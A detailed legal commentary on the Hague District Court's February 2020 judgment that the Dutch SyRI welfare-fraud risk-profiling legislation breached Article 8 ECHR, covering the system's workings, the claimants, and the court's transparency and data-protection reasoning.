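# The Dutch SyRI judgment of 5 February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights

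## How SyRI worked and who took it to court

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the Dutch legislation behind SyRI, a government system for flagging possible welfare and tax fraud, breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect (*onverbindend*), meaning the State may not apply them because they conflict with higher law.

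SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication. The Hague District Court described how it worked in paragraphs 3.1 to 4.33 of *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the official English version (ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878) of the Dutch original (ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:865).

The government used SyRI to look for fraud with social security, allowances and taxes, and for breaches of labour law (para 3.1). The system linked files that public bodies already held and checked the result against a *risk model*, a predetermined set of *risk indicators*. A risk indicator is a piece of information that makes a particular circumstance plausible (para 4.23). The government's explanatory memorandum, published with the decree in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), gives examples. Two benefit claimants may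 be listed at different addresses in the population register but live at the same one, which could point to concealed cohabitation. Or a benefit claimant may pay property tax on business premises. The end product was a *risk report*, a notice naming a person or company as worth investigating for possible fraud (para 3.2).

Sections 64 and 65 of the SUWI Act, the Dutch statute on the bodies that administer work and income schemes, provided the legal basis for SyRI, and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree set the conditions. The court calls these provisions together the "SyRI legislation" (para 4.1).

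### One project, from request to risk report

SyRI ran in separate projects, each of which began when two or more public bodies formed an alliance. The bodies that could join were the municipalities, the Employee Insurance Agency (UWV), the Social Insurance Bank, the Tax and Customs Administration, the immigration service and supervisors such as the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate (para 3.3).

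The memorandum in Staatsblad gives a hypothetical example. The Inspectorate, the tax authority and UWV suspect that some temporary employment agencies in the cleaning trade underpay their workers and pay no taxes or contributions. The tax authority has data on what companies have paid, the Inspectorate has records of the companies it has inspected and fined, and UWV has records of insurance contributions and work permits. They cannot feasibly check every employer and cleaner, so they ask to link the three files.

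In its request to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, the alliance had to state the concrete aim, the participants, the start date and duration, the data each body would supply, and the indicators and risk model it wanted (paras 4.20 to 4.22). Each participant judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, whether the harm to the people concerned was proportionate, and whether some less invasive method would do (para 4.25). A national steering group of the bodies involved in fraud control advised the Minister, who set the start date and announced it in the Government Gazette (para 4.26).

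Processing then took place in two phases. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation the ministry had set up in 2001 to combine government files, carried out the first. It merged the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, keeping the key in a separate file. It then ran the coded data automatically through the risk model, which had a score for each indicator and a threshold for a "potential hit". The agency decrypted only the data on the people, companies and addresses that the model flagged, and sent the Minister everything connected with them except the key file (paras 4.28 and 4.29). The government budgeted €264,000 a year for the agency's share of the work.

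In the second phase, analysts at the Inspectorate reviewed the decrypted hits and decided which were worth investigating (para 4.30). According to the memorandum, this step was needed because any risk model also produces chance hits that have an innocent explanation, and somebody has to set those aside. The analysis unit acted in the Minister's name and was also responsible for the risk model. Another part of the same Inspectorate could belong to the alliance that had requested the project.

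The Minister sent the surviving cases as risk reports to the alliance members that needed them for their statutory duties. The police and the Public Prosecution Service could not join an alliance or supply data, but could receive risk reports on request (paras 4.10 and 4.13). Every risk report also went into a register. Within 20 months of the project's start, recipients had to tell the Minister what the reports had led to, and the analysts could use this feedback to adjust the risk model (paras 4.15 and 4.32).

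The legislation set a separate deletion period for each stage.

| Data | Who destroyed them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project files still at the Benefits Intelligence Agency, including the key file | The agency | Four weeks after sending the hits to the Minister (para 4.29) |
| Data on a flagged person or company that did not become the subject of a risk report | The Minister | Four weeks after the end of the analysis (para 4.31) |
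| Remaining project data | The Minister | After feedback, and at most two years from the start of the project (para 4.31) |
| Entries in the register of risk reports | The Minister | Two years after registration (para 4.31) |

### The data, and what residents were told

Article 5a.1 of the decree listed 17 categories of data that a project could draw on (para 4.17). They covered:

- identity, housing, work, education funding, civic integration duties and pensions;
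- taxes, debts, movable and immovable property, and benefits, allowances and subsidies;
- grounds for exclusion from benefits, duties to seek a return to work, and whether a person had health insurance;
- administrative fines and other measures, a person's or company's record of compliance with the law, permits and exemptions, and trade data on companies.

Some data categories were broader than their names suggest. According to the memorandum, housing data included utility and rent records, property data included car ownership, and the exclusion grounds included being in detention. The decree limited two sensitive categories. Health insurance data covered only whether a person was insured, and return-to-work data covered only whether a person had a return-to-work duty and met it.

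People in a project area learned little of this. The only advance notice the law required was an announcement in the Government Gazette. Municipalities could also use a model letter to tell residents which bodies were cooperating, that these bodies were comparing information they already had, how the SyRI check worked and what happened after a risk report (para 4.26). Rotterdam used the letter for a project in the neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis, but no statute required it, and the court could not establish whether municipalities generally sent one (para 6.54). In February 2020, the journalism website The Correspondent quoted Maureen van der Pligt of the trade union federation FNV as saying that many residents had no idea anyone had examined their data.

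The authorities also did not have to tell a person about a risk report. Anyone could ask whether their name was in the register (para 4.14), though the memorandum allowed the Minister to refuse during an investigation. The register did not list people whose data had passed through the system without producing a report.

### Earlier file linking and the 2013 act

The practice predated the law. In 2003 the bodies involved signed a cooperation agreement for "intervention teams", which jointly tackled benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment (paras 3.5 and 3.6). In the Waterproof project two years later, investigators checked the living situation of social assistance recipients in 65 municipalities by linking water companies' consumption figures to the water boards' records (para 3.8). Very low water use may mean that a claimant lives somewhere else.

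The Dutch data protection authority criticised the linking of records in Waterproof. In response, the ministry's investigation service built a closed environment, the "black box", where it linked records and developed risk profiles for the regional teams. That project ended in 2010 (para 3.8). Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or a precursor. The court records that 19 of 21 completed projects took a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", in which a team investigated several addresses in one neighbourhood (para 3.9).

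Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in an act of 9 October 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2014. Çapkurt and Schuurmans, two administrative lawyers at Leiden University, write in their case note *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (2021) that the act passed as a *hamerstuk*, an item that the chamber approves without debate. Any concern in parliament, they write, was mostly about whether the law would cost more than it raised in fines.

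The sharpest recorded objections were to the draft decree. On 18 February 2014 the data protection authority advised the Minister, Lodewijk Asscher, not to submit it in that form. The authority wanted the selection of personal data to be clear beforehand and a fuller explanation of why the processing was proportionate. Asscher replied that the selection differed from project to project, so the decree could not specify it, and that the legislature had already weighed proportionality in the act.

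The Advisory Division of the Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, then gave its opinion on 15 May. The opinion and Asscher's answer appear in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014). The Division found the 17 categories so broad that it was hard to think of any personal data outside them. It said the list was supposed to limit the processing but seemed designed to leave as much room as possible. Checking each project did not solve this, in its view, because a rule that restricts a fundamental right must itself define the restriction as concretely as possible. The Division also asked whether people should be told about a risk report once the investigation was over, since those investigated without consequences would never think to ask.

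Asscher conceded several drafting points. He narrowed the wording on health insurance and the return to work, and put the rules for the register into the decree itself. But he kept administrative fines on the list and thought it undesirable to exclude data in advance. He also refused to notify people individually, arguing that it would take disproportionate effort and might reveal the method to "calculating citizens" who could then adapt their behaviour.

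These two opinions came too late to affect the vote on the act. But the Council of State noted that it had already made its point about concrete definitions when it advised on the bill, so parliament could have debated that point in 2013.

From 2015 the government launched five projects under the new rules: G.A.L.O.P. II, one on address fraud in Rotterdam's Afrikaander neighbourhood, and neighbourhood projects in Capelle aan den IJssel, Rotterdam (Bloemhof and Hillesluis) and Haarlem (para 3.10). All SyRI projects to that date had targeted what officials called problem districts. Privacy First, a privacy foundation and one of the claimants, cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster since its introduction. According to The Correspondent, the system flagged 1,263 addresses in Rotterdam before the mayor stopped the project there,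 and in another location nobody followed up any of the 41 addresses it produced. Privacy First attributes the mayor's decision to doubts about the legal basis, while The Correspondent attributes it to disagreement about the project's goals. With so little follow-up, the count of zero is weak evidence about the accuracy of the risk model, but it does show that the projects had not delivered what the government wanted.

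### The lawsuit

Before going to court, several of the claimants filed a freedom of information request for the risk models and data. Members of parliament later asked for disclosure too. Çapkurt and Schuurmans report that the government refused both requests, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to evade the system.

The claimants served their summons on the State on 27 March 2018 (para 1.1). Five were organisations: the Dutch Section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First, an umbrella organisation of psychotherapy and psychiatry practices, and the National Client Participation Council, a statutory body that represents benefit recipients in consultations with the authorities. The other two were writers, who are not named in the published judgment. One was Maxim Februari, a philosopher, lawyer and columnist, who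 compared SyRI to an interrogation room with a one-way mirror. FNV joined on the claimants' side without bringing claims of its own (para 6.17).

The claimants argued that the State was committing an unlawful act, and made nine claims (paras 5.1 and 5.2). In claims I to III, they asked the court to declare the legislation, or alternatively parts of it, and the data processing under it unlawful, on grounds that included Article 8 ECHR, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In claim IV, they asked the court to disable the provisions, which they said at the hearing was their main aim (para 6.1). Only this claim succeeded, and only in part. Claim V concerned the tax authority's duty of confidentiality, and claim VII concerned the lack of a processing agreement with the Benefits Intelligence Agency. In the remaining claims, they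 asked the court to order the State to disclose the risk models and indicators used in two projects (VI), stop processing personal data in SyRI (VIII) and destroy the data it had collected (IX).

The court ruled three of the seven claimants inadmissible. Dutch law lets an organisation sue for the interests that its articles of association commit it to protect, and NJCM, the Platform and Privacy First easily met that condition (paras 6.10 to 6.12). The State contested the standing of the psychotherapists' umbrella organisation because SyRI could not process medical data. The court accepted the organisation's standing because other categories, such as data on returning to work, could well concern its members' patients (para 6.13).

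The National Client Participation Council failed because it is a consultative body without legal personality, and no statute gives it the capacity to sue, as Dutch law does for works councils (para 6.14). The State had not raised this point. The two writers failed because they had shown no plausible connection between their own lives and data processing in SyRI. The legislation could in principle reach anyone's data, but this did not give them a sufficiently concrete and personal interest (para 6.15).

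Few individuals could have produced the facts that this last ruling required, because the authorities did not tell people that their data had gone through SyRI. The court did not address this difficulty when it rejected the writers' claims. The rejection did not affect the outcome, since four organisations remained as claimants.

### Article 8 and the power to set a statute aside

The first paragraph of Article 8 ECHR gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The second paragraph allows the government to interfere with that right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the listed purposes, which include national security, the prevention of crime and the economic wellbeing of the country (para 6.21). The Convention has no separate right to the protection of personal data, but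 the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), whose interpretation binds Dutch judges, treats data protection as fundamental to private life (paras 6.22 and 6.25).

The claimants had good reason to rely on a treaty, because Article 120 of the Dutch Constitution bars courts from testing acts of parliament against the Constitution, including its privacy right in Article 10. Under Article 93, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone do so once the government has published them, and Article 94 forbids the application of any statutory rule that conflicts with them. Article 8 ECHR is such a provision, so the court had to apply it (para 6.20). An ordinary civil court could therefore stop part of an act of parliament from being applied, although only parliament could repeal it.

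Neither side disputed that SyRI interfered with private life. The legislature had accepted this when it drafted the act, and had concluded that the interference was compatible with Article 8 (para 6.26). The parties disagreed about whether Article 8(2) justified the interference.

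## How the court applied the Article 8 test

The parties did not dispute the interference with private life, so the State had to show that the interference met every condition of Article 8(2). The Hague District Court divided the last condition, necessity in a democratic society, into two questions: whether there was a pressing social need for legislation like this, and whether the SyRI legislation struck a fair balance between its purposes and the intrusion on private life. The State lost only on the second question, which was enough for the court to find that the legislation violated Article 8.

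| Step | Outcome | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with private life | Both sides accepted it | 6.26, 6.42 |
| In accordance with the law | The court left it undecided | 6.66 to 6.72 |
| Legitimate aim | Both sides accepted it | 6.74 |
| Pressing social need | The State won | 6.75 to 6.78 |
| Fair balance | The claimants won | 6.80 to 6.107 |

### Full review, with restraint

The claimants wanted a full review of the legislation, and the State wanted restraint. The court agreed with each in part (paras 6.43 and 6.73). It said that its role was not to decide for itself how much the competing interests mattered to society, and that its position in relation to the legislature called for restraint. But it declined to review the legislation only "marginally".

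In a marginal review, a Dutch judge asks whether the legislature could reasonably have reached its conclusion. In a full review, the judge decides whether the legislation meets the conditions of Article 8(2), but can still defer to the legislature on particular policy judgments, such as how serious fraud is. The ECtHR calls this room for national authorities the margin of appreciation. The Hague court allowed "a certain margin" without saying how wide it was (para 6.73).

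The court relied on the margin of appreciation when it accepted the need for the legislation (para 6.76) and the wide range of policy areas in which public bodies could cooperate (para 6.96). It did not mention the margin when it assessed the safeguards. In practice, the State had considerable freedom to choose its aims and its instrument, but much less in deciding how to protect the people whose data it processed.

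The court also had to decide how serious the interference was, because a more serious one needs stronger safeguards. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet, while the State described it as a comparison of existing records using a simple decision tree (paras 6.45 and 6.47). The court adopted neither description in full, but it found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty follows (paras 6.59 and 6.60).

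### In accordance with the law

The legal basis for an interference can be an act of parliament, another binding regulation or judge-made law (para 6.66). SyRI was based on both an act and a decree. But the rules must also be accessible and foreseeable, meaning clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by them.

The claimants relied mainly on ECtHR judgments about mass surveillance and about the targeted interception of data in criminal and national security cases. The court did not treat these as direct guidance, because SyRI involved neither (para 6.67). It had already found that SyRI linked existing records from a closed list of categories, and that the legislation did not allow random data collection (paras 6.50 and 6.62).

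The Hague District Court drew on *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment in which the ECtHR held that the United Kingdom had breached Article 8 by keeping the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of people who had been suspected of crimes but not convicted. The facts were very different from those of SyRI, but the court considered the ECtHR's general statements on data protection relevant (para 6.68). According to these, domestic law must contain clear and detailed rules on the scope of a measure, and minimum safeguards on matters such as storage, use, access by third parties and destruction (para 6.69). How detailed the rules must be depends on how serious the interference is, and a court has to weigh the safeguards as a whole (para 6.70).

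The Hague court set out this standard but did not apply it. In *S. and Marper*, the ECtHR noted that the quality of the law was closely related to the question of necessity, and it left the quality question open once it had decided the necessity question. The Hague court did the same (paras 6.71 and 6.72). Weak safeguards count against legislation on both questions, and the court had already concluded that the safeguards in the SyRI legislation were too weak for the interference to be necessary.

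The court did not decide whether rules as open-ended as those in the SUWI Act and Decree are precise enough in themselves. The Council of State had raised much the same point in its 2014 opinion.

In *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, Rachovitsa and Johann (2022) use SyRI as an example to argue that digital welfare programmes are likely to fall short of the basic requirements of legality and of the protection against arbitrariness that human rights law demands. They add that governments' deliberate secrecy about algorithms undermines judicial oversight.

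The State's own defence gives their view some support. A foreseeable rule is one that people can adjust their conduct to, and the State withheld the risk indicators because people might adjust their conduct to them (para 6.49). But the State could have replied that benefit claimants could know what counted as fraud without knowing how inspectors chose whom to investigate. To rule on legality, the court would have had to decide which of the two the law must make foreseeable.

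The ECtHR has since developed the case law on which the claimants relied. In May 2021, its Grand Chamber held in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that bulk interception requires safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the outset. It also examined legality and necessity together, which supports The Hague court's view that the two overlap. But the case concerned interception by intelligence services, so The Hague court's reason for not relying on the earlier judgments would apply to this one too.

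### The aim and the need for the legislation

Both sides accepted that the legislation served a legitimate aim, the economic wellbeing of the country (para 6.74). The court also agreed with the State that the government should use new technology against fraud, as Çapkurt and Schuurmans record in their summary of the judgment.

The parties disagreed about whether there was a pressing social need. The claimants argued that the State had not shown that it needed such a severe instrument to maintain the social security system. They pointed to public unease about SyRI and said that its projects had produced no results (para 6.75).

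The court rejected this based on the State's figures, which the claimants had not contested. The State put social security fraud at €153 million, welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the damage to society from social security fraud at a further €135 million. The court also took into account indirect harm to the integrity of the economic system and to confidence in financial institutions (para 6.76).

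These amounts show that fraud was a substantial problem, but not how much of it SyRI could detect. Two of them may overlap, since both concern social security fraud. The court did not ask for more evidence, holding that ECtHR case law does not require proof beforehand that an instrument works. It was satisfied that SyRI was not unsuitable or disproportionate from the start (para 6.77).

That answer does not fully meet the claimants' argument. By February 2020 the government had been launching SyRI projects under the new rules for about five years, and the claimants were complaining about the results so far, not about a lack of proof in advance. The court was reviewing the legislation rather than the individual projects, which may explain why it did not go further. It also did not consider the poor results when it weighed the fair balance, so they never counted against the State.

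The claimants also said that the real problem was "access at the gate", and that the government could instead prevent fraud by demanding more proof when people apply for benefits. The court replied that they had not produced enough facts to show that such checks would remove the need for SyRI (para 6.77).

The court accepted the legislature's decision to create a legal basis for sharing data, and its choice of a secure technical system for linking files and producing risk reports (para 6.78). The remaining question was whether the legislation contained adequate safeguards for the way this system worked (para 6.79).

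### The fair balance

The court acknowledged that the legislation already contained safeguards, such as closed lists of bodies and data categories, the coding of identities and deletion periods (para 6.81).

Against this, the court weighed the large amount of data that could go into SyRI, the secrecy of the risk model and of the data used in each project, and the scope for adjusting the model later. It also considered the significant effect of a risk report on a person who did not know it existed (para 6.82). It concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for it to find the interference necessary and proportionate (para 6.86). It based this conclusion on several circumstances taken together rather than on any single defect.

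The court could not establish how far SyRI intruded on private life, and it held the State responsible for that uncertainty. This conclusion is narrower than a finding that SyRI intruded too far.

Two earlier parts of the judgment added weight to the claimants' side of the balance. The court had noted that, in data processing, the right to private life includes equal treatment and protection against discrimination, stereotyping and stigmatisation (para 6.24). This allowed it to consider the risk of bias under Article 8 without ruling on a separate prohibition of discrimination. According to Çapkurt and Schuurmans, it had also accepted that people are likely to be less willing to give the government their data if they do not trust it to protect their privacy. On that view, the public has an interest in privacy as well as in fighting fraud.

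The court then held that the State bore a "special responsibility" (para 6.84). The ECtHR had used this phrase in *S. and Marper* for any state "claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies". The Hague court acknowledged that the Dutch legislature claimed no such role and that the British case concerned the indefinite retention of DNA profiles, with a different intrusion and different safeguards, but it still applied the principle to the State.

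The court reasoned that new technology lets governments link files and analyse them with algorithms, which can intrude deeply on private life, and that the people concerned can hardly judge how this affects them. The legislature must therefore provide sufficient safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness (para 6.85). This reasoning has little to do with being a pioneer, since it would cover a government that adopts an established technique as well as one that invents it. It considerably extends a single sentence from *S. and Marper*. The summary published with the judgment goes further, because there the special responsibility follows from Article 8 itself whenever a state applies new technologies, with no mention of pioneers.

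The reasoning in paragraph 6.85 is persuasive without the British precedent, because ECtHR case law had already established the need for safeguards against arbitrariness. But the court did not explain what a special responsibility requires beyond those safeguards.

### Reading EU data protection principles into Article 8

The court measured the safeguards against three principles: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for compatible, specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). It took all three from EU law, namely the Charter and the GDPR. Yet it found a breach of Article 8 of the ECHR, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation from the EU. The outcome depends on the connection between them, which the court made in paragraphs 6.37 to 6.41. Its argument runs as follows:

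1. The ECHR guarantees a minimum level of protection for private life (para 6.37).
2. Charter rights that correspond to ECHR rights have the same substance and scope, but EU law may offer more protection. For personal data, the Charter and the GDPR do so in some instances (para 6.37).
3. It follows from the parties' arguments that Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter provide the same minimum protection as Article 8 ECHR (para 6.39).
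4. The parties' arguments also imply the converse: legislation meets the minimum standard of Article 8 ECHR only if it complies with the general data protection principles in the Charter and the GDPR (para 6.40).
5. Nothing indicates that the ECHR's minimum protection is less extensive than the protection those general principles offer (para 6.41).
6. The court will therefore interpret Article 8(2) ECHR on the basis of those principles (para 6.41).

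The first three premises show that EU law protects people at least as well as the ECHR. They do not show that the protection is equal, and premise 2 allows EU law to protect people more. The conclusion therefore depends on premises 4 and 5.

Premises 4 and 5 are both weakly supported. Premise 4 is an inference from the parties' arguments, but the parties to the case cannot settle between them what a treaty means. The court had said that it must follow the ECtHR's interpretation of Article 8, or interpret the article independently using the ECtHR's criteria (para 6.22). Premise 5 relies on a lack of contrary evidence, and the court cited no ECtHR judgment for it.

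The argument is more coherent if the court meant to separate general principles from detailed rules. The GDPR contains specific rights, such as the right to move one's data to another provider, that the ECHR may well not guarantee, but the two systems could still share general principles. Showing that they do would require support from ECtHR case law for each principle.

Dommering (2020), who annotated the judgment for the law reports *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie*, calls this part of the ruling a curious piece of circular reasoning. He agrees that the Charter follows the ECtHR's reading of corresponding rights and may go further, but he does not think this makes EU law "ricochet" back and change the content of Article 8 ECHR. The EU and the ECHR are different legal orders, and where the ECtHR's judgments mention EU law, they list it as relevant law, alongside national law.

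Dommering mainly objects to the legal ground the court gave for its decision. He thinks the court in fact also tested the legislation against Article 8 of the Charter and the GDPR, and should have said so in its declaration. The court had already set aside a Dutch transitional rule that would have prevented it from applying the GDPR. The rule kept the old law in force for cases pending when the GDPR became applicable, but the court held that an EU regulation takes precedence (para 6.28).

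He also says the court added these legal grounds on its own initiative. This is less convincing, because the claimants had invoked the Charter and several GDPR articles, as his own quotation from the judgment shows. But his main point holds. If the court had named EU law as a ground, it would not have needed premises 4 and 5. The choice also matters outside the Netherlands, because if these principles are part of Article 8 ECHR, they apply in every country that is party to the Convention, including those outside the EU.

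Çapkurt and Schuurmans are more favourable. They welcome the stronger legal protection and consider the use of the transparency principle one of the most innovative parts of the judgment, since judges applying Article 8 rarely rely directly on EU law. They understand why the court drew on the GDPR, which sets concrete standards that an organisation must be able to show it meets before it processes data.

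But they too observe that the court presented the link as a given. The ECtHR does recognise several principles of proper data processing, but it takes them from Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, and seldom refers to EU rules. Çapkurt and Schuurmans call this a missed opportunity, because Convention 108 is less detailed than the EU rules and has no transparency principle.

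This affects the three principles unequally. Purpose limitation appears in Convention 108, so the court could have found a basis for it in the Council of Europe's law. Transparency, which the court called the leading principle of data protection (para 6.87), had the least support in that law. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+* web page lists transparency among the convention's key principles, but it introduces the original and modernised versions together, so the list doesn't establish that the principle was in the original.

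The Council of Europe's *Modernised Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018), known as Convention 108+, adds an article on transparency that requires those who control data processing to inform the people concerned. It also adds a right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. This right would have been directly relevant to a person named in a SyRI risk report.

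Convention 108+ was not in force when The Hague court ruled, and it still was not by the summer of 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists only three ratifications before the judgment and shows that the Netherlands signed in October 2018 but has not ratified. The protocol needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

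The court could still have used the text as evidence. By February 2020 the Council of Europe had adopted it and the Dutch government had signed it, which suggests that European states already regarded transparency as part of data protection. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters worked in parallel with the EU's data protection reform and took care to keep the two consistent. The report also describes EU law as giving substance to the principles of Convention 108 and amplifying them. This weakens Dommering's sharp division between the two legal orders, although "amplifying" also implies that EU law goes further.

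A later ruling strengthens the case for relying openly on EU law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on the automated screening of airline passengers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person must be "able to understand how those criteria and those programs work". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges derived this requirement from the Charter's right to an effective remedy, so that people can make an informed decision about whether to go to court.

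## What the court could not check: the risk model, discrimination and the need for the data

Even the judges in the SyRI case could not find out how the criteria and programs worked. The claimants and the State described the system so differently that the judges' first question at the hearing on 29 October 2019 was what SyRI was, according to *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), an eyewitness report by Christiaan van Veen of New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice.

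### Deep learning or a decision tree

The claimants said the State used data mining and deep learning to sort citizens into risk profiles (para 6.45). Data mining means searching large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. In deep learning, a program learns such patterns from examples, and even its makers often cannot explain its results. The claimants relied on a later opinion on digital government, in which the Council of State's Advisory Division said that SyRI suited this kind of technique. The Division also warned that officials who use a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, and so cannot properly justify their decisions (para 6.46).

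The State replied that SyRI only compared existing facts, using a "simple decision tree" (para 6.47). It took this description from State Secretary Van Ark's answer to parliament, published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Ministers van Sociale Zaken* (2018). Van Ark explained that the model searched for people whose records showed many striking differences, and that the ministry then checked whether the differences had an innocent explanation. The cabinet had also told parliament that SyRI was neither self-learning nor a tool for predicting whether someone might commit an offence (para 6.48).

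The Hague District Court could not tell whether the State's description of SyRI was correct, because the State had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators and gave the court no other information that it could objectively verify. The State's reason was that citizens could adapt their conduct to the indicators. The court called the State's decision to withhold this information "a deliberate choice" (para 6.49).

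The court therefore kept current practice apart from what the legislation would allow.

| Issue | Current practice | What the legislation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and data mining | The court assumed that the State did not use them, because ministers had told parliament so (para 6.51) | It left room for both (paras 6.51 and 6.63) |
| Developing risk profiles from linked files | The court assumed that this did not happen, but could not establish it (para 6.53) | It left room for this (para 6.63) |
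| Using risk profiles | The court found that this was inherent in SyRI (para 6.53) | It provided for this through the risk model (para 6.53) |
| "Big data" | The court considered the label irrelevant, because it has no fixed definition (paras 6.52 and 6.64) | The same |

The decree defined a risk model as a set of *predetermined* indicators, but according to the court this did not rule out deep learning (para 6.51). The court did not explain why, but the word requires only that officials fix the indicators in advance. A learning algorithm could find indicators in old case files, and officials could then fix them before the next project started. The legislation also provided for changes to existing models and for new ones. At the time of the judgment, the Inspectorate had validated only one model, for the neighbourhood projects, and was developing others for certain companies and for addresses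 (para 4.24).

The court was reviewing the legislation, which answers a possible objection from the State that the court was judging a system nobody had built. The court's main criticism also did not depend on deep learning, because people outside the government cannot check even a simple decision tree if they cannot see it.

### How the scoring worked

The legislation contained no information about which facts could justify concluding that someone posed an increased risk. The parliamentary papers gave a few examples, such as a bank balance that grows explosively within a year, or a person with several lock-up garages who registers multiple vehicles in a short time (para 6.87). During the case the State added others, including a person who receives benefits as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for a married couple. It did not explain what verifiable information these examples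 were based on (para 6.88).

The State did disclose the outline of the scoring method. The model consisted of risk indicators, links and a cut-off point (*afsnijpunt*). How many points each indicator was worth depended on the purpose of the investigation and, among other things, on how likely the indicator was to occur. Less likely indicators were worth more points. A case that scored below the cut-off did not become a potential hit (para 6.89).

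The following example uses invented points and an invented cut-off of 7. It leaves out the links because the court did not record how they affected the score.

| Indicator | Points | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit for a single person, healthcare allowance for a couple | 5 | Yes | No |
| Very low water use | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Change of address in the past year | 1 | No | Yes |
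| **Total** | | **8** | **4** |

Resident A is a potential hit and Resident B is not. Suppose A is divorced and the tax authority has not updated its records. Correcting them would lower her score by 5 points to 3, well below the cut-off. To find the mistake, she would have to know that the system had flagged her, which indicators she had triggered and which records they came from.

She might also want to challenge the model. If low water use were worth 1 point instead of 3, her total would be 6 and she would not be a hit. Nor would she be one if the cut-off were 9. To argue for either change, she would need to know the points, the cut-off and the reasons for both. Because analysts at the Inspectorate made the final selection, she would also need to know why they had not accepted an innocent explanation.

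She would also need evidence that the indicators are linked to fraud, since a rare circumstance is not necessarily suspicious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 benefit claimants (2%) commit fraud. One indicator applies to 100 claimants, of whom 2 commit fraud. Another applies to 500, of whom 100 commit fraud. The first indicator would earn more points if only rarity counted. Yet the claimants it applies to are no more likely to commit fraud than the average claimant, while those with the second indicator are ten times as likely.

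The Inspectorate may have avoided this error. The State said that the Inspectorate had validated the models, and that the indicators had proved in practice to point to an increased risk. But neither the legislation nor the State's evidence in court gave any insight into how the Inspectorate had validated the models (para 6.89).

### *Inzichtelijk* and *controleerbaar*

The phrase "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" translates the Dutch *onvoldoende inzichtelijk en controleerbaar* (para 6.86). Something is *inzichtelijk* if people can see how it works, and *controleerbaar* if they can check it. The Dutch text uses a different word, *transparantie*, for the data protection principle of transparency (para 6.87). In paragraph 6.94, the court combines the two ideas when it says that it lacks *controleerbaar inzicht*, or verifiable insight. The State's outline of the scoring method gave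 the court some insight, but the court could not verify it.

The court therefore found it hard to see how a person could defend themselves against a risk report. It also found that people whose data had gone through SyRI without producing a report could not know whether the government had processed their data on proper grounds. The rule that their data had to be destroyed within four weeks of the analysis did not remove the need for transparency, because the right to private life includes being reasonably able to follow what happens to one's data (para 6.90).

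The State's answer to the first point, as Van Ark told parliament, was that a risk report was not proof of an offence and could not by itself justify enforcement. An authority had to investigate first, and the person could object to any penalty and appeal against it. But such an appeal covers whether the person broke the rules, not why the government selected them. It also doesn't help someone whom investigators clear, though the court had already found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even without a penalty.

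Deleting the data could also make later checks harder. Van Ark reported that the SyRI project in Capelle aan den IJssel had produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to 41 addresses for the project team. The government had since destroyed the data, as the decree required, and could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure. She also said that the Benefits Intelligence Agency had kept files from Capelle and from the G.A.L.O.P. II project in Eindhoven for almost a year and a half past the decree's deadline, though only authorised staff had access to them.

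### Secrecy and the risk of evasion

The court found the protection inadequate because the legislation neither let anyone see how the risk model and its indicators worked nor made up for this secrecy with other legal safeguards (para 6.95). The legislature could therefore either let people see how the model worked or add safeguards to compensate for the secrecy. The court did not say that the government had to publish the model, and it refused to order the State to disclose the models used in two projects.

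The State had a real interest in secrecy. At the hearing, its attorney referred to an earlier pilot that had used water consumption to find people who falsely claimed to live alone, and argued that claimants who knew about this indicator might leave their taps running. A running tap could indeed make an empty home look lived in, though CHRGJ reports that some people in the courtroom snickered.

The argument is weaker for other indicators. A person who receives one benefit as a single householder and another as part of a couple can remove the mismatch only by changing what they tell one of the authorities. If they correct the false statement, the government has achieved what it wanted. The government had also published several indicators in the parliamentary papers.

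The risk of evasion is a reason to keep the model from the public, but not from a court or an independent inspector. Van Ark argued that detection and enforcement outweighed the general interest in openness. This does not settle whether they also outweigh an individual's interest in knowing why the system flagged them.

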